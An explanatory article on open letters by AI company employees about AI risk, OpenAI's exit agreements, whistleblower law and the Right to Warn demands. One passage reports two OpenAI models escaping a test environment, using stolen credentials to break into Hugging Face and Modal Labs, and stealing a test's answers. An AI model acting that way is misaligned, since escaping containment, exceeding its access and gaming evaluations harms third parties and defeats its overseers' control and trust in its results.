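# Open letters by AI company employees that invoke inside knowledge of AI risk

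## The letters, their signers and the companies they worked for

Between June and September 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other artificial intelligence (AI) companies signed three public statements about the dangers of AI. In the first, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten others argued that AI companies knew a good deal about those dangers that they did not share, and asked the companies to let their staff speak about them. In the second, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), Kokotajlo and William Saunders urged California's leaders to enact SB 1047, an AI safety bill. In the third, signed in September, more than 100 employees backed the same bill.

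Scientists and company heads had warned about AI before. The employees could add that they had worked where the systems were built and had seen things there that an outsider would have trouble checking. In July 2026 a much larger group of employees signed a fourth text, "Pacing the Frontier". Chief executives and chief scientists signed it alongside their staff, which makes it a useful comparison with the letters of 2024.

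### Frontier AI companies and AGI

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general AI models. California legislative staff, in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. Few companies can afford to make them. SB 1047 targeted models that cost $100 million or more to train, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*. The four companies that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm; and Meta, which owns Facebook.

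Some of these companies have a goal beyond selling today's products. OpenAI (2024), in a letter opposing SB 1047 to the bill's author, described itself as a laboratory founded in 2015 to create safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all humanity. Saunders and Kokotajlo used OpenAI's own definition of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans." This definition is loose because it includes no test for deciding when a system qualifies, so two people can accept it and still disagree about how far off AGI is. Saunders and Kokotajlo also wrote that, before reaching AGI, companies might create systems capable of unprecedented cyberattacks or of helping someone to make biological weapons.

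### What employees can know that outsiders do not

While an AI company is training and testing a model and deciding whether to release it, hardly anyone except its employees can find out what the model can do. On the day the Right to Warn letter appeared, SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) noted that OpenAI had recently started training the successor to GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. Outsiders knew from this that a new model was coming, but only people at the company could observe its development.

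Test results are a second kind of inside information, meaning facts known within a company but not public when someone makes a claim about them. A developer may test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, or whether users can get around the safeguards against such help. The Right to Warn letter said that companies had substantial non-public information about what their systems could and could not do, how adequate their protective measures were, and how large the risks of different kinds of harm were. It said the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

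Saunders and Kokotajlo alleged that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 in India in violation of its internal safety procedures, and that it had suffered a major security breach while claiming to have strict security controls. A better documented case dates from July 2026. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased research prototype, broke out of a closed test environment and reached the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI disclosed the episode on 21 July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the models had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs.

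Outsiders could hardly have assessed the prototype beforehand, since OpenAI never meant to release it. But the case also complicates the claim in Saunders and Kokotajlo's August letter that if a developer does something seriously unsafe, "the employees at the lab will be the first to know." Nolan reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. OpenAI's staff could explain the cause only later. Knowledge is also uneven within a company. After the incident, OpenAI encrypted the prototype and closed it to its own researchers.

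### The extinction statement of 2023

An earlier and more famous warning did not invoke inside knowledge. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a California nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its hundreds of signatories included the heads of three leading companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. TIME also found that senior executives of Microsoft and Google had signed it, and that nobody from Meta had.

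The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in 2023, relied on its signatories' expertise rather than inside knowledge. It is easy to confuse with the employee letters because it also came partly from within the industry and involved some of the same people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google, signed it and endorsed the Right to Warn letter a year later. But the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* described a coalition that included philosophers, economists, pandemic scientists and climate scientists, most of whom had presumably never seen an unreleased model. The statement's stated aim was to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared that concern. The signatories did not accuse any company of withholding information or ask for a particular law or company policy.

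### OpenAI before the first letter

Eleven of the 13 people who signed the Right to Warn letter worked or had worked at OpenAI, which had been through an unsettled half-year. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, but he returned within days. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, resigned amid disputes over how much priority safety should have, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jan Leike, who had co-led the "superalignment" team's research on controlling AI systems smarter than humans, left the same month and explained in a public post that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Also in May, Vox revealed exit agreements under which departing employees who criticised the company could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI then formed a Safety and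 Security Committee, whose members, SiliconANGLE reported, were Altman, three other board members and five engineering executives.

Two kinds of contract come up repeatedly in what followed. In a confidentiality agreement, a person promises not to reveal a company's non-public information. In a non-disparagement agreement, a person promises not to criticise the company, whether or not the criticism draws on anything secret. For example, an engineer who thinks her former employer is reckless because of an unpublished test result could say so under a confidentiality agreement, as long as she didn't reveal the result, but a non-disparagement agreement would bar her from calling the company reckless at all.

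A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation, usually their own. Whistleblower protections are legal rules that bar employers from punishing people for reporting certain wrongs or dangers. In 2024 California's existing protections mainly covered reports of violations of state law, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). A company could train a dangerous model without violating any state law, so an employee who reported it might not have been protected.

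### The four texts

Two weeks after the Right to Warn letter to AI companies appeared, California legislative staff quoted it at the start of their analysis of SB 1047, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required the biggest developers to test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks, reduce the risks they foresaw, and leave employees free to report dangers to the state. The legislature passed it in late August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Its sponsors expressed regret in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

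| Text | Date | Addressee | Signers | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn letter | 4 June 2024 | Advanced AI companies | 13 current and former employees: 11 from OpenAI, 2 from Google DeepMind; 6 anonymous | Four commitments that would let staff criticise the company and report risks without retaliation |
| August letter | 22 August 2024 | Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses of California's legislature | 2 former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo | Enact SB 1047 |
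| September statement | 9 September 2024 | The public, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision | Between 113 and about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other companies | Support for SB 1047 |
| 2026 statement ("Pacing the Frontier") | 28 July 2026 | The US government | 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies on the first day, 1,324 by 2 August | Support for an international effort to build the means of pacing automated AI research |

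The signatures on the Right to Warn letter show how exposed its signers felt. The four who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, was the only named signer still working at one of the companies concerned. The other six named signers had left OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Three prominent computer scientists, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter but were not among its 13 signers.

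Saunders and Kokotajlo had already resigned from OpenAI when they wrote the August letter. They explained that they had joined the company to help make its systems safe and left after losing trust that it would develop them "safely, honestly, and responsibly." They were responding to OpenAI's letter against the bill, sent the day before.

Tech.co reported 113 signers of the September statement, while Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) put the number at around 120. Citing the San Francisco Standard, Tech.co added that 37 of them worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Those 37, about a third of the list, were publicly contradicting their employers. Signers at Anthropic were in an easier position because Amodei had given the amended bill qualified approval in August. Senior staff were better represented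 on this list than on the first one. Leike signed, as did Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI.

Two years later, there were many more signers. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a programmer who posts as akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the day of publication and counted 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signers were still a small share of the companies' staff. Andrew Trask divided the signatures by staff numbers from LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind, as reported by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The LinkedIn numbers are rough, but the order of magnitude is probably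 right.

In 2026, Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta joined rank-and-file employees in signing, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. An OpenAI employee who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 had reason to fear for their job or shares, whereas signing the 2026 statement meant agreeing with the company's official position.

Several people signed more than one of the texts. Saunders and Kokotajlo signed all three from 2024. Nanda and Daniel Ziegler signed the Right to Warn letter by name and signed again in 2026, by which time Ziegler worked at Anthropic. Leike and Olah signed in September 2024 and in 2026. Sutskever left OpenAI three weeks before the first letter and did not sign it by name, but he was on the 2026 list by August. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic was also on the list by then. Anthropic had endorsed the 2026 statement, but Coxon evidently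 did not think the statement was enough. He resigned that September and, in a remark Lichtenberg quoted, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives."

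## What stopped employees from speaking publicly

An OpenAI employee who left before May 2024 and publicly criticised the company risked losing equity worth as much as several million dollars. OpenAI dropped that threat about two weeks before the Right to Warn letter appeared, after Vox published the contracts. Staff were still bound by the confidentiality agreements they had signed on joining, and whistleblower law offered them only narrow protection.

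### The exit documents

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, share-like stakes in a holding company. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of a person's units vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three. People in the technology industry usually think of vested equity as salary they already have, and Vox reported that OpenAI's staff did too. But the agreement cancelled all the units of anyone who left and did not sign a "general release of claims" within 60 days.

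A general release is normally a promise not to sue over things that have already happened, so a new employee who read this clause would have had little reason to worry about it. But the clause let the company settle the form and substance of the release, and staff saw the actual document only when they resigned. OpenAI (2024) first sent a letter that acknowledged the resignation and repeated the 60-day deadline. The General Release itself contained the expected waiver of legal claims, along with these terms:

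- In exchange for signing, the employee kept their vested units and received nothing else (paragraph 1).
- The employee promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone, "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" (paragraph 14). This promise had no end date.
- The employee promised to keep the terms of the agreement secret forever, except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family (paragraph 10).
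- An employee who broke these promises owed OpenAI damages, and the company could also take back the equity and recover its legal fees (paragraph 11).
- Disputes went to private arbitration instead of a court, with the winner's legal costs normally falling on the loser (paragraph 20).

So OpenAI paid for a lifelong promise with equity that the employee had already earned, and the secrecy clause hid the promise. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. Strictly, paragraph 10 covers the agreement's terms, but a former employee could hardly have explained their silence without revealing one of them. Outsiders could easily take that silence for contentment. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong that the researcher Adam Scholl co-wrote, said that more than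 500 people may have signed. Its list of former staff included people who had taken senior jobs at the American and British government institutes that test AI models. A regulator or tester who had secretly promised not to criticise OpenAI would have had a conflict of interest. However, some of the people on the first version of the list replied that they had never signed.

The deadlines added pressure. Employees had 60 days to save their units, but the General Release lapsed if they did not sign it within seven days. Vox obtained emails in which OpenAI representatives refused requests for more time to find a lawyer. One representative warned an employee who had asked for two more weeks that not signing "could impact your equity."

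When another former employee hired a lawyer and still declined to sign, OpenAI changed its approach and told him he would be unable to take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales that the company organised. Because OpenAI was private, its staff could not sell their units on a stock exchange and had to wait for these sales. OpenAI's holding-company agreement let management decide who could take part. An employee shut out of every tender offer would still own the units but might never turn them into money.

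Former employees disagreed about how much the non-disparagement clause forbade. Scholl treated the liability as unlimited in his post, so a critical blog post could in principle cost its writer more than they owned. Beth Barnes, who signed the release and later led research at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replied that she had always assumed reasonable, factual criticism was allowed. Lawyers had since told her the agreement was probably unenforceable. Jacob Hilton, who had also been subject to one of the agreements, thought Scholl read a neighbouring clause, on interference with OpenAI's business relationships, far too broadly. Barnes and Hilton may well be right about what an arbitrator would have decided, but OpenAI could hurt a critic who still held units without winning a case, since it controlled when and whether that person could sell.

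### What Kokotajlo stood to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign the exit agreement and told the New York Times that he was prepared to forfeit all his vested equity, worth roughly $1.7 million. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, he wrote in a LessWrong comment on 11 May that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. The two figures imply that the family had about $2 million and would have had about $300,000 left.

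Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. Refusing to sign gave him only part of that freedom, because the confidentiality agreement he had accepted when he joined still applied.

Kokotajlo probably kept his equity. Piper first reported that he had to surrender it, and he evidently expected to. But he resigned in April, so his 60 days to sign could not have run out before 31 May, and by then OpenAI had promised not to cancel anyone's equity. The company told former staff in a memo that the promise applied whether or not they had signed. On 24 May a LessWrong user wrote that Piper's reporting had pushed OpenAI to give Kokotajlo his equity back. That remark is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the dates and the memo. Kokotajlo could not have foreseen any of this when he turned the agreement down.

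Because Kokotajlo had not signed, he was free to tell people about the agreement he had refused. Scholl's post names three other former employees who were not bound by it, either because they had declined to sign or because OpenAI never offered it to them, but Kokotajlo's refusal was the one that became public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom AIWI quotes, exaggerated slightly when he wrote that nobody knew about the agreements earlier because everyone before Kokotajlo had signed.

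### OpenAI's reversal in May 2024

Piper's article came out on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone did not sign an agreement. Piper's sources close to the company saw this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

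The next day Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised and said that OpenAI had never used the provision and that he had not known about it. On 22 May OpenAI announced that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clauses they had already signed, except where OpenAI had agreed not to disparage them in return.

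Altman's claim that he didn't know is hard to reconcile with the documents. On 10 April 2023 he signed the holding-company agreement that contained the 60-day clause, and all three signatures on its last page are his. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier, but his signature is on an exit letter that spelled it out. The signatures don't prove that either man lied, since executives do sign long contracts without reading every clause. But somebody at OpenAI understood the clause, because the company's representatives were using it that spring to hurry people into signing.

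Altman's assurance also did not cover the sale of equity, which a company can block without cancelling the equity itself. When Vox asked about this, an OpenAI spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. The spokesperson did not address people who had refused to sign.

OpenAI released former staff by email, and the wording varied. In some emails, the company said it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. Others lifted only the promises not to disparage OpenAI and not to poach its staff or business, which left the secrecy clause in force. One recipient, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, realised he still couldn't reveal that the agreement existed, and asked the company for permission to talk about it. Barnes pointed out that the original agreement required both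 parties to sign any amendment, so the legal status of an informal email was unclear.

At the end of May, Scholl could find only five people who had publicly confirmed their release, and he suspected that OpenAI had left many others out. Piper disagreed in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. She had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the release and many more after it, and had not heard from anyone OpenAI had not released. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get an email, but they could get a release by asking. Her evidence is better than Scholl's because most people have little reason to announce that a contract has lapsed.

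The exception for mutual agreements mattered because, according to Piper, it covered Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI. Yet Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) quoted a spokesperson as saying in August that OpenAI had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees" in May. Either the company had since dropped the exception or the spokesperson overlooked it.

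### Terms at Anthropic and other companies

Anthropic also had non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. People began discussing them publicly in July 2024, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, then said on LessWrong that Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June, two weeks after Piper's first article. He added that the company would not enforce existing ones and that anyone who had signed was free to say so. Anthropic's terms look less coercive than OpenAI's. Companies usually offer severance as extra pay, so a person who refuses to sign loses the severance but keeps what they have earned, and AIWI reports no threat to vested equity at Anthropic.

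Less is known about the other companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, checked whether each company had explicitly stated that its confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements could not block whistleblowing about safety. In its January 2026 index, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies 0. A company that scored 0 had published no such assurance, but its contracts might not stop employees from speaking.

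### Confidentiality and the gap in whistleblower law

Barnes thought that the non-disparagement clause had never been the main obstacle, and OpenAI's reversal left the others in place. In her experience, confidentiality agreements did more to suppress criticism about safety, because they cover anything an employee has observed inside the company. She also said that a company might informally pressure critics by sharing less with them or making life harder for their colleagues. Many researchers also preferred to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

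Current employees had the simpler worry of being fired. That worry remained in October 2026, when twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers after OpenAI had fired safety researchers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) observes that the firings also showed that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

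In 2024, several federal and California rules protected employees' disclosures regardless of any contract they had signed, but only on certain subjects and to certain recipients.

| Rule in force in 2024 | What it protected | Why it helped little with AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 21F-17(a) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Contact with the SEC about possible violations of securities law | The danger had to involve something like misleading investors |
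| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal, 2002) | Reports of fraud, mainly by staff of publicly traded companies | OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (federal, 2016) | Revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, to report a suspected violation of law | The employee had to suspect a violation, and could not go to the press |
| National Labor Relations Act (federal, 1935) | Employees, other than managers, acting together over pay and working conditions | Most dangers to the public are not working conditions |
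| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Reports to a government agency or a superior of a suspected violation of state or federal law | The same two limits as the trade secrets act |

Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented the Right to Warn signers without charge, told the New York Times that whistleblower protections typically covered reports of illegal activity. If a researcher had learned that a model gave real help with making a biological weapon, and that the company planned to release it after a week of testing, the researcher would have had no violation to report, because no federal or California statute set a minimum amount of testing. Kokotajlo alleged that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this, but even if it was true, the companies would have broken their own procedure rather than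 a law.

If a company told investors that it tested every model thoroughly and then did not, an employee could report this dangerous practice to the SEC as possible fraud. But the SEC's rule protects people for what they tell the SEC, not for signing an open letter. The Right to Warn signers therefore asked the companies for commitments, and legislators in California and Congress later took up the gap in the law.

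### The complaint to the SEC

In 2024 at least one current or former OpenAI employee challenged the company's non-disclosure agreements under securities law. Kohn (2024) said in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that his law firm had filed a formal complaint with the SEC, then sent the commission's chairman a letter on 1 July urging him to investigate immediately. Whistleblowers also gave the letter to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, and the Washington Post broke the story on 13 July.

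The complaint did not have to show that OpenAI's models were dangerous, or even that the company had defrauded anyone. Rule 21F-17(a) forbids any action that impedes a person from talking to the SEC about a possible securities violation, and a contract can do that without the company ever enforcing it. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's firm, set out four alleged violations:

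- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret agreements that themselves violated securities law.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

The General Release that Vox published supports these allegations only in part. Paragraph 12 barred employees from disclosing proprietary information without written consent from the chief operating officer, and it made no exception for regulators. But paragraph 5 stated that nothing in the document prevented an employee from filing charges with a federal agency or giving information to its investigations. The allegation about payments has firmer support, because under paragraph 5 the employee also waived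 any money that might result from an agency's claims on their behalf. OpenAI could have argued, though, that the waiver in paragraph 20 covered recovery "from OpenAI", whereas the SEC pays its awards out of a government fund. The complaint concerned OpenAI's employment and severance agreements generally, so Kohn may have had other contracts with worse wording.

Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell past and current staff about their right to report. In response, OpenAI publicly said that its whistleblower policy protected employees who raised issues with any government agency, and that it had already changed its exit process. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023 and how often employees had asked for permission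 to disclose information to federal authorities.

No outcome of the complaint is publicly known, and AIWI, whose account runs into 2026, found no disclosed action by the SEC. The commission usually keeps its investigations confidential unless they end in charges, so it may have looked into the complaint and closed it, or never opened a case. It has continued to enforce the rule against other companies. On 22 May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

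## The Right to Warn letter: its argument and four demands

The Right to Warn letter, signed by 13 people, asked AI companies to make up for the gaps in whistleblower law by promising not to silence or punish staff who warned of risks.

### Organisers, lawyer and endorsers

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler organised the letter, according to O'Brien's Associated Press report from the day the letter appeared, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*. *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety, and the Right to Warn* (Center for Humane Technology, 2024) names Saunders as one of the writers. Kokotajlo had just put most of his family's wealth at risk to stay free to criticise OpenAI. Ziegler, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021, had no comparable grievance. He had not been afraid to speak up internally, and told O'Brien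 that he was "less interested in scolding OpenAI" than in getting every frontier AI company to accept more oversight.

Neel Nanda signed for a similar reason. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the signers' statements in *OpenAI #8*. Nanda wrote in his statement that he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. He wanted to show that the appeal was not only about OpenAI, and he thought any company trying to build AGI had to earn the public's trust.

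Lawrence Lessig offered Kokotajlo free help after Vox published the exit agreements on 17 May, and Kokotajlo passed his name on to others who felt the same way, according to Gazetteer SF. The group therefore had Lessig's help for at most 18 days before the letter came out, which may explain some loose drafting. Lessig had earlier represented Frances Haugen, who leaked internal documents from Facebook. About a week after the letter, he told Gazetteer SF that he was representing 15 former OpenAI employees. Seven of the signers were former OpenAI employees, so at least eight of his clients had not signed. He said his clients still worried about being liable if they spoke, and that he was considering a lawsuit and new legislation.

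Three scientists, Hinton, Bengio and Russell, endorsed the letter. Hinton and Bengio had together won computer science's highest award, and Russell was a professor at Berkeley. All three had already warned that future AI systems could threaten humanity's existence, so their endorsement made the claim that the risks were serious more credible. They could not confirm what OpenAI's staff had seen, since none of them had worked there. In *AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak up for whistleblower protections* (2024), Russell told The Drum that the letter was brave and effective, "particularly as it's coming from the inside". He said OpenAI could no longer ask governments to trust it on the grounds that it had the experts.

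### The argument

The signers reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI carries serious risks, from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction.
2. AI companies know things about these risks that the public does not, and have only weak obligations to share them.
3. The companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and special forms of corporate governance will not change that.
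4. Governments do not yet oversee the companies effectively.
5. Current and former employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account.
6. Employees cannot do so, because confidentiality agreements bind them and whistleblower law mostly protects reports of illegal acts.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* makes a deliberately broad claim about risk, so a reader who thinks extinction is far-fetched can still accept the rest of the letter. It supports the claim by citing statements by AI companies, governments and other experts, and a company could hardly dispute a danger it had acknowledged itself. Ziegler told O'Brien that the signers were also worried about fairness, misuse and job losses. Jacob Hilton hoped for support from researchers who study algorithmic fairness, who have often been impatient with talk of extinction.

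Hilton gave the clearest example of what only insiders know. OpenAI had published its rules for testing models for catastrophic risks, called the Preparedness Framework, and he considered them thorough and well drafted. But only employees could tell whether the testers had enough time to follow the rules, and an employee who found that they didn't had "no one to turn to but the company itself".

Kokotajlo seemed to weaken this part of the case on *Hard Fork*, a New York Times podcast, shortly after the letter came out. Gazetteer SF reported that when he was pressed for examples of recklessness, he replied that people did not need OpenAI's secrets to understand the dangers of AGI because public information was enough. He may be right about AGI in general, but public information can't settle Hilton's question of whether a particular company is keeping a particular promise.

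The signers presumably had OpenAI's structure in mind when they dismissed "bespoke structures of corporate governance". A nonprofit board controlled the company and was supposed to put its mission ahead of profit. The board used that power to dismiss Altman. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recalled that the vast majority of employees then threatened to quit, and that most of the old board left after he returned. Carroll Wainwright, another signer, left OpenAI in June 2024 and said his faith in the nonprofit structure had "significantly waned", according to AIWI.

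This episode also raises a problem for the signers, because the employees they wanted the public to rely on had just sided overwhelmingly with the chief executive, and many held equity that would be worth more if the company grew quickly. Most staff at an AI company have the same financial reasons to avoid oversight as the company does. The signers' argument still holds because it needs only a few employees who are willing to speak up, but it would be a mistake to take the others' silence as reassurance.

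The signers saw warnings from staff as a temporary substitute for government oversight. They wrote that employees had this role "so long as there is no effective government oversight", and Kokotajlo told the New York Times, in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted, that he wanted a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" to be in charge. Someone could therefore accept all six steps of the argument and conclude that the state should inspect AI companies, a conclusion the signers would probably have welcomed.

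A more awkward objection is that the signatories asked for voluntary promises from companies they did not trust to share information voluntarily. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, reports that several wanted regulation to require whistleblower protection instead of leaving it to corporate commitments. Saunders described the demands as "principles, not laws" that showed where both law and company policy should go. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company keeps a promise to test its models properly, but an employee who receives a non-disparagement agreement, or loses a job for criticising the company, knows at once that it has broken the promises the letter asked for.

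*The Open Letter*, a commentary from CASMI, a centre at Northwestern University, criticised the signers for worrying about their contracts instead of warning people about bias, misinformation and loss of control. Platformer also found the letter's charges thin, but allowed that the contracts might be the reason.

### The four demands

Each demand concerns a different kind of information, which is easy to miss in the letter. Saunders made the distinctions explicit in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defined trade secrets and other intellectual property as the part of a company's confidential information that would help a competitor copy its systems, and a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in the future.

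| Demand | Information it concerns | Example of a breach, from Saunders |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements against risk-related criticism, and no loss of vested benefits because of it | Public information and personal opinions | OpenAI threatens to cancel the vested equity of people who won't sign |
| A verifiably anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Confidential information | A phone line leads to one board member, who can tell who is calling |
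| A culture of open criticism, including in public | Confidential information, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | A company invites staff to post frankly about safety work, then reprimands those who post anything negative |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information after other processes have failed | All confidential information | An employee ignores a working channel and posts a rant that reveals intellectual property |

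OpenAI had already conceded much of the demand about criticism when it dropped its non-disparagement clauses in May. Hilton pointed to a related threat in the agreements that staff signed on joining, under which an employee fired "for cause", including for breaching confidentiality, could lose vested equity. He credited OpenAI with recently withdrawing that clause too, but noted that the company could still fire people and sue them for damages.

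The anonymous channel was the most practical of the four proposals and depended most on institutions outside the companies. Saunders wanted a concern to reach the board, a regulator and the independent organisation at the same time, so that executives could not suppress it. The independent organisation would have to keep the company's secrets, but it would need enough standing to announce that it had received several concerns about an issue and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. This would warn the public without releasing the underlying documents.

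In 2024 it was unclear who would have received these reports. Saunders suggested the Federal Trade Commission, for concerns within its remit, and a government body with technical expertise but no regulatory power. The American and British institutes that tested AI models would have fitted the second description. But *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system, found that the US government had no clear place to receive voluntary reports about AI capabilities. A company that wanted to comply in full would therefore have had to help set up an organisation to receive the reports.

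The signers' demand for open criticism included the freedom to reveal some confidential information. Saunders imagined a company whose managers openly say in meetings that they don't care whether their AI system makes fair decisions. Those remarks are confidential, but revealing them would not help anyone copy the system, so he thought an employee should be able to do so. He thought an employee would be abusing this freedom if she used it to attack her manager over something unrelated to the company's systems.

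The demand about retaliation has two parts. If a company has an adequate anonymous channel, employees should try it first and go public only if it fails. Until the company has one, they should "retain their freedom" to go straight to the public, though "retain" is an odd word because their contracts forbade this. The second part gives companies a reason to build a good channel, since having one would greatly reduce the number of disclosures they had to tolerate. But it would also have taken effect immediately at any company that accepted the letter before building one.

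Saunders's categories also show that the last two demands may conflict. Suppose a company has a good channel, and an employee holds information that is confidential but not a trade secret. The demand for open criticism seems to allow her to publish it immediately, while the demand about retaliation requires her to use the channel first. The signers did not say which demand takes precedence. They probably meant that she should use the channel first, since they accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, but a company's lawyers would want this stated explicitly.

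### A hard case: an alarming test result

In a hypothetical case, an employee reads an internal report that an unreleased model could guide a novice through several difficult steps in growing a dangerous virus, and that testers broke its safeguards in an afternoon. Managers still plan to release it in two weeks. The company has a hotline, but calls go to its legal department.

This hotline doesn't meet the letter's standard, because it reaches neither a regulator nor an independent organisation. The employee could therefore go to the press the same day, and the company should not punish her. She would only have to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

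The demand about retaliation limits how much confidential information employees may disclose only by the word "unnecessarily". In this case, the public would need to know that the model had failed a biological test, that its safeguards were weak and that the company intended to release it. Nobody would need the name of the virus, the testers' questions or the method that defeated the safeguards. Yet the company could easily deny an accusation made without evidence, and the obvious way to prove it would be to publish the report. The demand for open criticism protects trade secrets, but Saunders read the demand about retaliation as covering all confidential information related to a concern.

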